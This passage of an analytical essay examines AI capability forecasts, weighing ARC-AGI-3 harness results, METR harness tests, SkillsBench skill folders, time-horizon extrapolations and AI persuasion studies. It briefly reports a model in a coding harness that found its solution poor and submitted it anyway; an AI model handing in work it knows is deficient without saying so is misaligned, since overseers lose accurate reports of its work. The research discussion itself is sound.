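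If general capacity matters most, the large model that never read about tax should do much better than the small model that never did, and nearly as well as the large model that did. If the skill comes from practice with the subject, both models that never read about tax should do badly, and extra compute should help them little. The developer could also set problems that leave out the tax rules. On either view, models that never read about tax should do worse on these problems, so the results would show how much difference the missing text made.

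Some existing models come close to the first half of this comparison. Ruan and colleagues included StarCoder, a family of models trained on computer code, and BLOOM, a family trained on many languages. In both, general capability rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute, as in more ordinary families. This is some evidence that learning from one kind of text helps a model with others. But one of the eight benchmarks tested programming, and code often includes comments and instructions in ordinary English. The families also differ in many ways besides their data, so differences between them at the same level of compute could have several causes.

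Another approach, which Epoch AI suggests, is to test models on an unusual task and see whether their scores match their general capability. A close match would favour the deep world, but only if developers had not trained their models for the task. Outsiders can't easily check that, as Cotra pointed out. The choice of benchmarks could also bias the result, since researchers pay more attention to those on which the best models do badly. A laboratory that knows its own training data could avoid the first problem by inventing a task after training had finished. It could avoid the second by choosing the task before seeing any model attempt it, and publishing the result whatever it was.

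## What changes when the same model gets better tools or instructions

If a model does better when only its harness or instructions change, the old harness or instructions caused at least part of its earlier failure. One of the largest such improvements is on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games that come with no instructions.

### Games that nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs the tests. In the first two, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one grid into the other. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning, then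 complete increasingly difficult levels.

The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to make knowledge useless in the games. The games rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they must differ from existing video games and from each other. A lack of factual knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for a low score.

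The score measures how efficiently an AI learns each game. For every level it completes, in outline:

level score = (actions a typical person needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

An AI that takes 100 actions on a level where people take 10 scores 1% for that level. A cap limits the reward for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can think as long as it likes between them.

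ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the ones ARC Prize uses to rank models.

### A better model and a better harness

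When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An AI could score almost that much by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 ranking games and failing everything else. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal set-up that is the same for every company's models. With a second harness, the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

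The change of model from Opus 4.6 to Astra therefore added 62 percentage points, and the change of harness added 37. On a scale of log-odds, the order reverses. The log-odds of a score p are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p):

| | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Standard harness | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 6.9 |

Measured in log-odds, the better model added 5.8 and the better harness added 6.4. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Near 100%, a gain of a few percentage points can be a large proportional fall in failures.

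But log-odds are only a rough guide here, because they suit a probability of success and this score isn't one. An AI would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than people, or if it matched people on levels worth 63% of the total and failed the rest.

Log-odds also exaggerate small differences between scores near 100%. Astra's 62.7% came from its maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it thinks, but its 99.9% came from a lower setting. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it scored 98.6%. Using this score, which is only 1.3 points lower, reverses the result. The harness then adds 36 points, or 3.7 in log-odds, and the better model adds more on both scales.

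We can't tell from these three scores whether the model and the harness are complements or substitutes, because nobody has published a fourth score for Opus 4.6 on the same games with equivalent context management. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, made the mistake of comparing only two scores, Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models had used different harnesses.

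The 62-point gain need not come from general capacity either, because Astra may have been trained on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that this kind of training happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning when the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize keeps the ARC-AGI-3 ranking games private and made them unlike the public ones, but a developer could still have generated thousands of games in the same format and trained a model on them.

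### What the second harness supplies

Language models often generate hidden reasoning before they reply. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and the brief notes accompanying them, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the transcript passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the model had access to at most about the last 42 grids.

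OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns. The other, compaction, summarises a long transcript instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

The Provider Adapter does the same for Astra and contains no hints about the games. Its 37 points came from letting the model build on its earlier thoughts, so they are poor evidence that Astra had lacked knowledge of the games. A human tester who forgot her plan after every move would also have done badly, so testing Astra with the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions people played under.

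ARC Prize reasonably defends the Standard harness. The harness gives a model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it keep any notes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize also told OpenAI that leaving out company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes both scores.

Astra's results with both harnesses come closer to the four-way experiment, with reasoning effort in place of a stronger model:

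| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain from harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Because the games are too easy for Astra, its scores don't settle whether the harness and reasoning are substitutes or have separate effects. They look like substitutes in percentage points, since going from no reasoning to the maximum added 27.5 points with the Standard harness and 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. But Astra already scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, which left little room for improvement. In log-odds, the effects look nearly separate, since switching to the Provider Adapter added 4.0 with no reasoning and 3.7 with maximum reasoning.

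Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra can stand in for the weaker and stronger models. With both at maximum effort, a harness with better context management added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Astra gained more despite having less room to improve. This suggests that stronger models benefit more from better harnesses, but only tentatively, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on the harder private ones. It is safer to conclude that the model mattered a great deal, since Astra did better with the minimal harness on the harder games than Sol did with the improved harness on the easier ones.

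### Tools and notes for the same games

A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35.

*ARC-AGI-3* infers from this that specially built harnesses don't carry over from the games their designers have seen to new ones. The example only partly supports that, because the Duke team had worked with three other games and their harness did carry over to TR87. The BP35 result shows that Opus 4.6 lacked something else there, possibly reasoning ability or a different tool.

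ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict the guards' patrols and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. People who emphasise general capacity expect an able mind to make the tools it lacks, as Astra did here, but it still needed PRO-LONG to run the programs.

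Written notes can also help. Agno, an AI software company, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 37.3 to 96.4 when it had notes written by GPT-5.6. Agno was testing its own product. If the notes describe the same games, the model was also partly following a walkthrough. The result would then show that one model can pass experience to another in writing, but it would be little evidence of how well either handles an unfamiliar game.

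By November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller models scored far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, compared with 72.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The list includes one score per model but not the harness used. If Haiku had the same context management as Sonnet, keeping its earlier reasoning helped it little, which would be another sign that model and harness are complements.

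### Popular coding harnesses made little difference

In February 2026, METR found that changing the harness gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 almost no benefit (METR, 2026). It usually measures time horizons with two fairly simple harnesses of its own, and critics had wondered whether models would do better with Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which the models' developers had spent much more effort improving.

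METR's ReAct harness runs a simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, METR's other harness, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Claude Code and Codex also run simple loops, but they give the model longer instructions, which include keeping a to-do list. Claude Code can start extra copies of the model to search files or plan.

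METR randomly resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons to compare the harnesses. Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex did better than Triframe, METR's own harness, in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably slightly better for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

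The popular harnesses also led to strange behaviour. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code finished a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR notes that these harnesses are mostly meant for people who check in on the agent's work, which nobody does during its tests. It also thinks minor changes to the versions of the harnesses it used might have helped moderately.

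METR's result is compatible with the large gain on ARC-AGI-3. All four of METR's harnesses let the model do the work it needed to do, so METR was comparing adequate harnesses with more elaborate ones. On ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness lacked something that Astra relied on, and filling a gap like that can help much more than improving a harness that is already adequate.

METR did not run a weaker and a stronger model in the same two harnesses, so the design doesn't allow a classification. METR does mention preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If those results hold up, a harness's value depends partly on how well it suits a particular model, and a single ranking of harnesses would be misleading.

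### Procedures written by experts

Harnesses such as Claude Code can also load skills, which are folders of written instructions for a kind of job, often with scripts, templates or examples. A skill is like the handbook an experienced employee might leave for her successor. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested how much these folders help on 87 tasks in eight fields. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted each task three times with the folders and three times without, and a program checked the results.

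To keep the skills from giving away the answers, contributors had to write each one for a whole class of problems, and automatic checks rejected any that contained expected outputs or the exact commands from the solution. The task instructions didn't mention the skills, so the agent had to notice and open them itself.

Expert-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Some tasks improved far more, such as one about detecting intruders in a computer network, where the success rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

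The average probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the conditions made no measurable difference, so their collection favours tasks where skills matter. They also didn't test whether irrelevant text of the same length would have helped. Because skills can include working scripts, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of knowledge from those of tools.

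The gains varied by field in a way that fits the idea that the models lacked knowledge. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues suggest that models had already learned more about programming and mathematics in training, so skills had less to add. In finance and economics, the field closest to the tax return, success rose from 19.1% to 33.3%. Two-thirds of those attempts still failed with an expert's instructions available, and the agents' records show that many failures came after the agent had opened the right folder.

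Longer instructions often helped less. Performance improved by about 20 points on tasks with compact or standard-length skills and by 0.7 points on tasks with the most comprehensive ones, though the tasks may also have differed. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of these skills prescribed a correct but needlessly complicated procedure, or replaced a simpler method that had been working.

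### Procedures that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skills before attempting each task:

| Model and harness | Change with expert's skills | Change with its own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Models scored worse with skills they had written themselves, although the general-capacity view expects a capable model to be able to produce the missing procedures. Some of these skills contained confident mistakes, which suggests that the models lacked knowledge they couldn't work out by reasoning. But the models also sometimes failed to find the folders they had just written, or spent effort on writing skills that they needed for the task itself. These problems come more from the set-up than from missing knowledge. The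 size of the loss is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, gives an average loss of only 1.3 points on the same benchmark, apparently from an earlier round of testing.

The models also had no experience to draw on. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, each model wrote its skills after seeing the task and used them at once. An employee writing a handbook before her first day wouldn't produce a good one either. The benchmarks that let agents revise their notes over a series of tasks better test what a model can teach itself.

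Agents benefit considerably from having the right skill folder already in place. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) repeated the SkillsBench tasks under more realistic conditions. Agents did substantially worse when they had to choose which skills to load, when useful skills were mixed with distracting ones, and when they had to search a collection of 34,000 skills.

### Whether small models can catch up

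A weaker model with expert-written skills can outperform a stronger one without them. MiniMax M2.7 succeeded 34.9% of the time with skills, compared with 29.7% for its successor, MiniMax M3, without them. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 44.7% with skills, slightly above Opus 4.7 without them. But GPT-5.4 Mini reached 41.4% with skills, 10 points behind GPT-5.5 without them.

That kind of comparison doesn't show that skills and model strength are substitutes, because a weaker model can overtake in this way even when skills help the stronger model more. Li and colleagues ran 15 models in the same harness, OpenHands, and four pairs of models from the same companies give all four scores:

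| Weaker and stronger model | Weaker: without → with skills | Stronger: without → with skills | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.1 Pro | 16.0 → 20.1 | 33.8 → 52.8 | +14.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7, M3 | 18.1 → 34.9 | 29.7 → 53.0 | +6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 | 29.9 → 41.4 | 51.5 → 67.3 | +4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 | 33.5 → 47.2 | 45.7 → 54.1 | −5.2 |

Three pairs look like complements and the Claude pair looks like substitutes, in both points and log-odds. A rough calculation that treats every attempt as independent gives each interaction a margin of error of 10 to 12 points, so only the Gemini result is clearly different from zero. Flash Lite seems to have been too weak to make much use of an expert's instructions.

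Across all 15 models, the success rate without skills had a correlation of about −0.1 with the gain from adding them, so the gain had little linear relationship with model strength. Instead, gains tended to rise and then fall as models got stronger. The weakest model gained least, several in the middle gained more than 20 points, and some of the strongest gained 7 to 11. Plausibly, a model needs a certain ability before it can follow a procedure, while a strong one already knows some of what the procedure contains.

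Li and colleagues ran three models both in OpenHands and in their developers' own harnesses, so the same data also test harnesses and skills together. Without skills, the developer's harness made little difference for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 did about 5 points worse in Codex. That resembles METR's result. But skills added more in the developer's harness for all three models, by 3.9 points for GPT-5.5, 5.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7.1 for Opus 4.7. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but together they suggest that harnesses and skills slightly increase each other's benefit. A harness that doesn't improve results on its own may still help a model find and use good instructions.

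### Expressing the gains as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, compares improvements like these with the gains from using more compute to train a model. It reviews published results for tools, prompts, harnesses and similar additions, and estimates how much more training compute would have improved performance by the same amount, which it calls the compute-equivalent gain. For most of the additions, the estimate was more than five times the original training compute.

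The calculation is simple if a benchmark score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points from the addition ÷ points from ten times the compute)

Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points and a search engine adds 7. The search engine helps as much as multiplying the compute by 10^0.7, or about five. Forecasters can use this number to include tools in models based on effective compute, such as Cotra's and Davidson's own.

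Those estimates predate reasoning models and most useful agents, so the fivefold figure is now mainly of historical interest. The method also works best when tools and compute are substitutes. If they are complements, the same tool helps a better model more, and an estimate made on a weak model will be too low for a better one. In the Gemini results, for example, the same skills added 4 points for Flash Lite and 19 for Pro.

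The Duke harness would be equivalent to an enormous increase in training compute on TR87 and to no increase on BP35, even for the same model. Some additions have no equivalent in training compute. For example, no amount of training would give the tax agent a supplier's password.

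## What each view implies for forecasts

A forecast of when an AI agent will manage the tax return depends on how the agent could get the information in the folder of passwords and notes. If a better model would find that information for itself, the date depends on how fast models improve. If somebody has to write it down, the date depends on how soon firms do so. If the agent can learn a firm's habits only by working there, the date depends on when agents become able to learn that way.

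### Trends, inventories and breakthroughs

People who think general intelligence explains the gap can forecast by extending a trend. They pick a measure such as effective compute or METR's time horizon, estimate the level a job requires, and work out when the trend will reach it. But the trend may not continue. In 2023, developers could still increase training compute quickly by spending more on chips already for sale. Cotra and Kokotajlo expected that within a few years, further growth would depend on expanding the chip industry. According to Habryka's summary, Kokotajlo thought AI would probably transform the economy before developers reached that point, while Cotra thought it would more likely do so afterwards. This disagreement was one reason their forecast dates differed, although they used much the same model.

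If knowledge decides, a forecaster needs an inventory. She lists the skills in each occupation, checks which of them developers have training data or practice environments for, and estimates how fast they will supply the rest. The last few skills matter a lot. Suppose that developers have covered 99% of all skills, that the gaps are scattered at random, and that each job needs 50 skills. The share of jobs for which AI has every skill would be:

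0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

Developers would have to supply 99.98% of the skills for AI to cover 99% of jobs. An AI could seem able to do almost everything while people still had to finish a large share of jobs.

An inventory may also predict which jobs AI learns first. Cotra had expected an agent good enough to book her flights and restaurants before models could do programming tasks that take a person an hour, but the programming came first. Developers had huge amounts of code to train on and could test programs automatically. Poor vision may also have held back the booking agents. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

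Someone who thinks AI only lacks knowledge and tools can therefore expect it to catch up early or late, depending on why those are slow to arrive. General tools such as a browser are quick to add, as Aschenbrenner expected, but people took generations to work out how to prepare manioc, and every firm has habits that nobody has written down. In Habryka's dialogue, Kokotajlo concluded that the limit over the next five years might be "schlep & conviction" instead of compute, meaning the tedious work of making models useful and the companies' willingness to do it. Money can buy more of that work, and programming agents can take over some of it, but both help less when people have to wait years for results.

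Forecasters who think learning from experience explains the gap have less data to extrapolate from, because tests of lasting improvement are so new. They can instead estimate the chance that somebody will find a better method in any given year. In mid-2025, Patel gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, which is about 9% a year if the yearly chance is constant. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, or about 18% a year. On this model, each year without a breakthrough moves the median a year later, while a forecast based on a trend stays the same as long as the trend holds. The constant yearly chance is a simplification, since Patel expects gradual progress. Repeated results from tests such as *ContinualSkillBench* may eventually provide a trend.

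Kokotajlo's earlier date depends on general capacity in one field. He expects that once AI is better than people at programming, it will speed up AI research enough to produce within months a learning method he might otherwise have expected in 2032. Eli similarly argued that agents could help researchers find any missing ideas. Kokotajlo and Patel gave nearly the same date for the tax return, and Kokotajlo thought they seriously disagreed only about learning.

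### When AI could do a month of work

In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings still to go was:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated in its April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At four months per doubling, it would reach a month in about 14 months, in the summer of 2027. At the seven months per doubling that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, it would take two years.

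Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as their target partly because new employees often finish settling in and start producing value after about a month. They reasoned that an AI able to handle a month-long task might learn its way around a company the same way. In March 2025, their central estimate for reaching that horizon on software tasks was mid-2029, with an 80% confidence interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, AI could reach it as early as 2027. The faster trend has been more accurate so far. Working back from mid-2029 at seven months per doubling gives a horizon of roughly four hours in May 2026, a quarter of what METR reported for Mythos.

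Extending the line any further is risky. On its tracker, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few tasks are that long, and people have rarely timed the ones that are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured lengths. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leaves out models above 16 hours when it extends the trend to a month and a year of work. It also calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products.

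The 16-hour figure could be too high or too low. METR (2026) thinks correcting for errors in the task lengths might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. However, METR bases most task lengths only on successful human attempts. Kwa and colleagues think this makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, which would make the models look less capable than they are.

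Such errors change the date less than one might expect, because each doubling takes only a few months. Other adjustments matter more:

| Adjustment | Extra doublings | Extra months at four per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the 16 hours by 30% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Require 80% success instead of 50% | 2.3 | 9 |
| Allow for missing context | 2.3 to 4.2 | 9 to 17 |
| Apply the trend to operating a computer by sight | 5.3 to 6.6 | 21 to 27 |

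The second row uses the ratio of about 0.2 between the 80% and 50% horizons that Mineault and colleagues found in METR's data. The third row uses the times of METR's contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If a newcomer needed that much longer to do an insider's month of work, AI would be able to do that work between spring and late 2028 instead of summer 2027. This delay is probably too long, because the 5-to-18 ratio comes from a handful of short repairs and a newcomer catches up during a longer job. The last row may also be too pessimistic, since it reflects older models.

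Allowing for context in this way assumes that a more capable model can make up for what it doesn't know, as a newcomer does by reading old files and asking questions. If only the owner knows the information and the agent can't ask him, a longer time horizon won't help, and the trend can't be used to forecast when AI will be able to do that job.

METR's results also suggest that length isn't the only thing that makes tasks hard for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A model with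 a month-long horizon would probably still fail every time at some month-long jobs, and trying again wouldn't help an employer who needed one of those done.

The same arithmetic gives a date for Patel's week-long tax job. In May 2026, a self-contained 40-hour task was 1.3 doublings away, or about five months. Adding 9 to 17 months for context and 9 months for 80% reliability gives a date between spring and the end of 2028. Patel also chose 2028, although he thinks the trend leaves out what matters most. Because the two forecasts agree, the tax job will do little to show who is right. A better test is whether the agent that prepares the return needs less help the following year.

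### How earlier forecasts are doing

| Forecaster | Event | Year of forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 2023 | 2027 |
| Cotra | AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 2023 | 2036 |
| Erdil | AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 2023 | 2063 |
| Patel | AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish | 2025 | 2028 |
| Patel | AI learns on the job as well as a person | 2025 | 2032 |
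| Kokotajlo | AI learns on the job as well as a person | 2025 | 2028 |

None of these dates has arrived, and a median can't be right or wrong by itself, since the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event will come later. But some evidence already bears on the reasons behind the forecasts.

The 2023 question was when AI would be able to replace the workers, not when firms would replace them, so slow adoption can't explain a miss. People could still argue about whether to count an agent that would do the job well if properly briefed. Kokotajlo's median of four years, which ends in late 2027, looks too early. Even with an expert's instructions, agents in the SkillsBench experiments failed two-thirds of their attempts at finance and economics tasks. By mid-2025, Kokotajlo had moved his median for when AI would rapidly improve itself from 2027 to 2028.

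Cotra moved the other way. About a year after the dialogue, she wrote that her forecasts had become substantially shorter and were now similar to Greenblatt's. He had placed himself halfway between her original view and Kokotajlo's, using the geometric mean:

√(4 × 13) ≈ 7 years

Her main reason was that AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. The improvement also seemed to carry over into real use, though she was less sure about this and still had no agent she would trust to book a flight. She therefore gave more weight to general progress than to an obvious gap in what agents could do.

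Erdil's median of 40 years came mostly from doubt about the model itself. He said that if he fully accepted the compute-based approach, he would more or less agree with Cotra, but he gave it only a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI. These statements imply a good deal of pessimism. Suppose that the compute-based approach gives an 80% chance of reaching the 99% mark within 40 years. For the overall chance to be 50%, the chance if that approach is wrong has to be only 20%:

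(0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 50%

Evidence since then has weakened Erdil's case. Greenblatt thought that progress was already substantially faster than in the future Erdil had described as typical. The best models in *Reason to Play* also came close to passing the video-game test that Erdil had accepted as a reason to shorten his forecast. But the models didn't retain what they learned beyond a session, so Erdil could reasonably move to an earlier date without adopting Kokotajlo's.

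Kokotajlo also asked Erdil a narrower question. He had ideas for machine-learning experiments but couldn't program, so he wanted to know when AI could write and debug the code while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. He thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and understood Erdil to think it probably wouldn't happen within 15. By 2026, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could do this kind of engineering, so Kokotajlo seems to have been right, or very nearly. But his question left the scientific judgement to a person, and those agents did worst at judgement.

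### Whether AI has beaten trained people at forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain competitive at two skills however capable AI becomes, and this prediction doesn't depend on how quickly firms adopt AI. On the site of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they write that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". The prediction has no end date, so evidence can refute it but never fully confirm it.

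The best AI systems now seem to forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test with two kinds of question. Some ask about data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, while others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI had already matched superforecasters on the data questions. A system from the company Cassi then ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute considers the market questions a better test in some ways, because looking up statistics and working out base rates helps with the data questions, and language models are well suited to both tasks.

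Copying market prices could explain some of this success. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but the objection is reasonable. An AI that repeats a good market's price will look like an expert even if it cannot forecast anything itself. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 437 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons.

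AI has had mixed results in forecasting tournaments. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest on a forecasting site, a bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged from results up to May 2026 that AI was approaching the combined forecast of all Metaculus users but was still far from the site's professional forecasters. Even if a bot won a Cup, it could have been lucky. If ten bots and ten people of equal skill entered, a bot would come first half the time.

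This part of the prediction has survived so far, since matching superforecasters is not the same as meaningfully outperforming them, and many of the ForecastBench questions aren't about geopolitics. But even if it continues to hold, it may show little about AI's general capacity. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possible futures. Either top forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, and AI will level off near them, or AI will keep improving until it is far ahead. In the first case, people would keep up only because forecasts could hardly get any better, and AI could still overtake them in fields with more room for improvement.

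AI has done much better at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' opinions on British policy in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. When 43 of the debaters returned after training against the AI that had beaten them, they were not significantly more persuasive than before. None of the 275 human persuaders in these two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

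In a later experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average than those who chatted about something neutral. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, so these results don't refute it, though they would refute a broader prediction that AI can't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuasion. Changing an opinion isn't an action, and giving a few pence to charity is a mild sacrifice that the donor may be glad to make. A stricter test would be to try to talk people into a ruinous investment, but ethics committees are unlikely to allow that with real savings.

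The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers detectably affected a new decision made about four and a half months later.

How the AI won is relevant to choosing between the three views. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

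At the same length and speed, the AI was no better than a well-prepared champion. Its advantage seems to come from how many facts it can produce in a short conversation, which depends more on knowledge and speed than on better reasoning. A forecaster who assumed AI had to reason better than expert persuaders before it could overtake them would have predicted too late a date.

### Why forecasts in 2026 still differ by decades

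*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, found that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' date would be later, because half of 80% is only a 40% chance by 2050.

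Kokotajlo's 2028 and the experts' 2050 are forecasts of different events. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would start to improve itself rapidly, which might require little more than great skill at programming and AI research. The experts were forecasting AGI, which their survey defined as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation with scarce data or slow feedback could delay AGI by this definition for years, just as a few missing skills can hold up a large share of jobs in an inventory.

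The forecasts also handle missing abilities differently. The AI Futures Project extends a capability trend and expects better programming to lead to better learning, so its forecasters treat a weakness in learning from experience as a short delay. The survey doesn't use a single model, and its respondents may have different reasons for their dates. However, a median of 2050 is hard to reach by extending the recent trend in time horizons. In May 2026, a time horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours) was seven doublings away, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. Someone who accepts that trend and still expects AGI in 2050 must think that the trend will slow sharply, or that many jobs require something METR's tasks don't measure.

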